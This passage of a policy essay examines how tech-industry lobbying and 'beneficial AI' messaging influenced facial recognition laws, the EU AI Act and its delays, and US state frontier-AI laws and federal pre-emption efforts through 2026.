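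The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, for roughly the opposite reasons to the ACLU's, so it was not simply what Microsoft and the police wanted. Washington previously had no state law specifically limiting how the police used facial recognition. SB 6280 made the rules stricter, but they were weaker than the pause campaigners had asked for. It gave people no new right to sue, so someone arrested after a false match would have to rely on other laws.

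The branding probably helped make regulation look like the responsible middle course. Smith called the law "necessary and pragmatic", according to The Washington Times (2020), and a legislator could vote for it without seeming hostile to technology or civil rights. We can't tell whether this decided the vote without knowing what the 27 senators would otherwise have done. Some might have supported a pause, and others might have preferred no law.

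Other governments were not persuaded, and at least five local ones banned their own agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, had joined San Francisco in passing bans by the end of 2020, although IBM had called such bans unhelpful and Microsoft was promoting its alternative. King County, which includes Microsoft's headquarters, followed in June 2021. Some places later changed course for their own reasons. Virginia largely stopped local police from using facial recognition in 2021 but allowed it again the next year, when many politicians were worried about crime.

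### How the EU's AI Act took shape

In the European Union, years of corporate promises about ethical AI did not prevent a binding law. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts, many of them from industry, to write ethics guidelines. One member was Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who accused companies of funding ethics research to delay regulation. He worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained in 2019 that the group had removed the term from its final text. But in 2021 the Commission proposed a law that banned several uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. The final AI Act kept such bans, so any advantage industry members gained by softening the guidelines was short-lived.

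The EU's AI Act mostly sets rules according to how people use AI, which is what IBM had recommended. But the EU had for decades regulated toys, lifts and medical devices according to their risks, so the Commission probably didn't need IBM to suggest the idea.

Companies had a more visible effect on the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. OpenAI and others lobbied to keep these models out of the strictest category, and the European Parliament set separate duties for them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that lobbyists had appealed to national interests to get better terms for local companies. One also described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing-power threshold for the stricter duties.

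The EU's AI Act was passed over industry objections, though the objections changed parts of it. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models have to provide some information about them, and developers of the most powerful ones also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers of open-source models are excused from some of the paperwork, unless their models are in the most powerful group. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

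Beneficial-AI branding played a fairly small part in that dispute. Supporters of lighter rules mainly argued that Europe needed its own AI companies to compete with foreign rivals. France and Germany had promising developers in Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and wanted them to catch up with OpenAI. Lobbyists also had many chances to make the case in person. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

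The Act left many details to a code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues cite an assessment that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Developers of the most powerful models must still deal with four risks: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

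This outcome isn't clear evidence of influence by companies that warn about catastrophe and would rather not discuss discrimination, though it might look like a success for them. The experts who led the work included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks independently of the industry. The code also asked for more than some companies would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, but Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act.

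### "Simplifying" the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, by up to 16 months. These duties had been due to start in August 2026. The Commission presented the delay as simplification. Birhane and colleagues object that it had uncritically adopted the industry's demand before the Act was fully in force. They add that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had openly called for deregulation that October. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, similarly links a "narrative attack" on regulation to a growing "regulatory chill" in the EU in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

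This is the best evidence from the Act's history that a corporate message became official policy. Companies had complained about red tape, and the Commission then promised to cut it. But their message was about the expense of rules, a complaint that firms in other industries could also make, and not about the benefits of AI.

The Commission was making similar changes in other fields. Earlier in 2025 it had proposed lighter rules on companies' environmental reporting and on farming, neither of which had much to do with AI companies' advertising. A report on Europe's weak economic growth by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had put pressure on the Commission to help businesses generally. The Commission also had a practical reason to delay the AI rules. The technical standards setting out how companies could comply were late, so a firm making recruitment software might have had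 to obey a law without knowing which tests would satisfy it.

This comparison suggests that the Commission would probably have relaxed some of its AI rules even without a campaign about the benefits of AI. Technology companies may still have influenced which rules it relaxed and how long the delay would be.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone ahead with laws on the most capable AI models while Congress has argued about whether to stop them. The states' first major attempt, California's SB 1047, failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI and other companies had opposed it.

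Some of Newsom's reasons resembled the industry's. He objected that the bill would regulate models by their size and cost, without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. IBM had been making a similar argument for years. But he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who depends on those companies for tax revenue and jobs has a reason to listen to them, however they advertise. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their work influenced a milder bill, SB 53. Three states have since passed comparable laws:

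| Law | Signed | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Duties similar to California's, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

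At least two of these laws passed over objections from parts of the industry. Trade groups opposed SB 53, though Anthropic endorsed it, and the investors behind Leading the Future opposed the RAISE Act. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. SB 1047 would have required audits too, so Illinois adopted one of the main duties that California had given up.

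Counting laws can understate the industry's influence, because opponents of a bill may lose the vote but still change the text. In New York, the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes before signing it, and the maximum fell to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that lowered the maximum from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. The changes also brought the law closer to California's. Companies wanted that, but a governor worried that developers would leave for a state with easier rules might have wanted it too.

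*Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislatures seldom need to pass laws for a particular technology, because courts can handle most harms with older rules on fraud, negligence and contracts. It also warns that such laws tend to entrench large firms, though SB 53 spares smaller developers its heaviest duties. But a court can usually compensate people only after a model has harmed them, and a published safety plan might help someone notice the danger before then.

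### The push to override the states

Many AI companies and investors have asked Congress for a single national standard, which would override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a measure overriding state AI laws to a defence bill.

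In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as "banning state-level AI regulations", but a president cannot repeal a state's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a state AI law, about a week after the order.

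The Senate's vote is strong evidence that companies could not simply get what they wanted, but weaker evidence about what the public or the senators thought of AI. Many Republican governors and attorneys general opposed the moratorium to protect their states' powers, and others were worried about children's safety or musicians' rights. A senator who believed advertisements about AI curing disease could still have voted against the moratorium so that Tennessee could protect its singers from imitation.

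The administration's support for pre-emption also has several possible causes. Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and AI investors had helped fund his campaign and joined his government. These investors had direct access to the president and did not need to change public opinion first.

The campaign for pre-emption has used some beneficial-AI branding, such as Leading the Future's promise to publicise the opportunities that AI creates for workers, but its main argument is that companies cannot follow 50 sets of rules. Birhane and colleagues found complaints about unclear or inconsistent rules in 7% of the articles they studied. The complaint has some merit, because a developer that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California needs lawyers who know both laws. But the developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours,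 and it can publish the same safety plan in all three states.

The inconvenience would be a better reason for a national standard if Congress kept the main duties in the state laws. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 was controversial partly because it would have overridden state laws without giving the federal government comparable powers. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any of the three laws, and those in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January.
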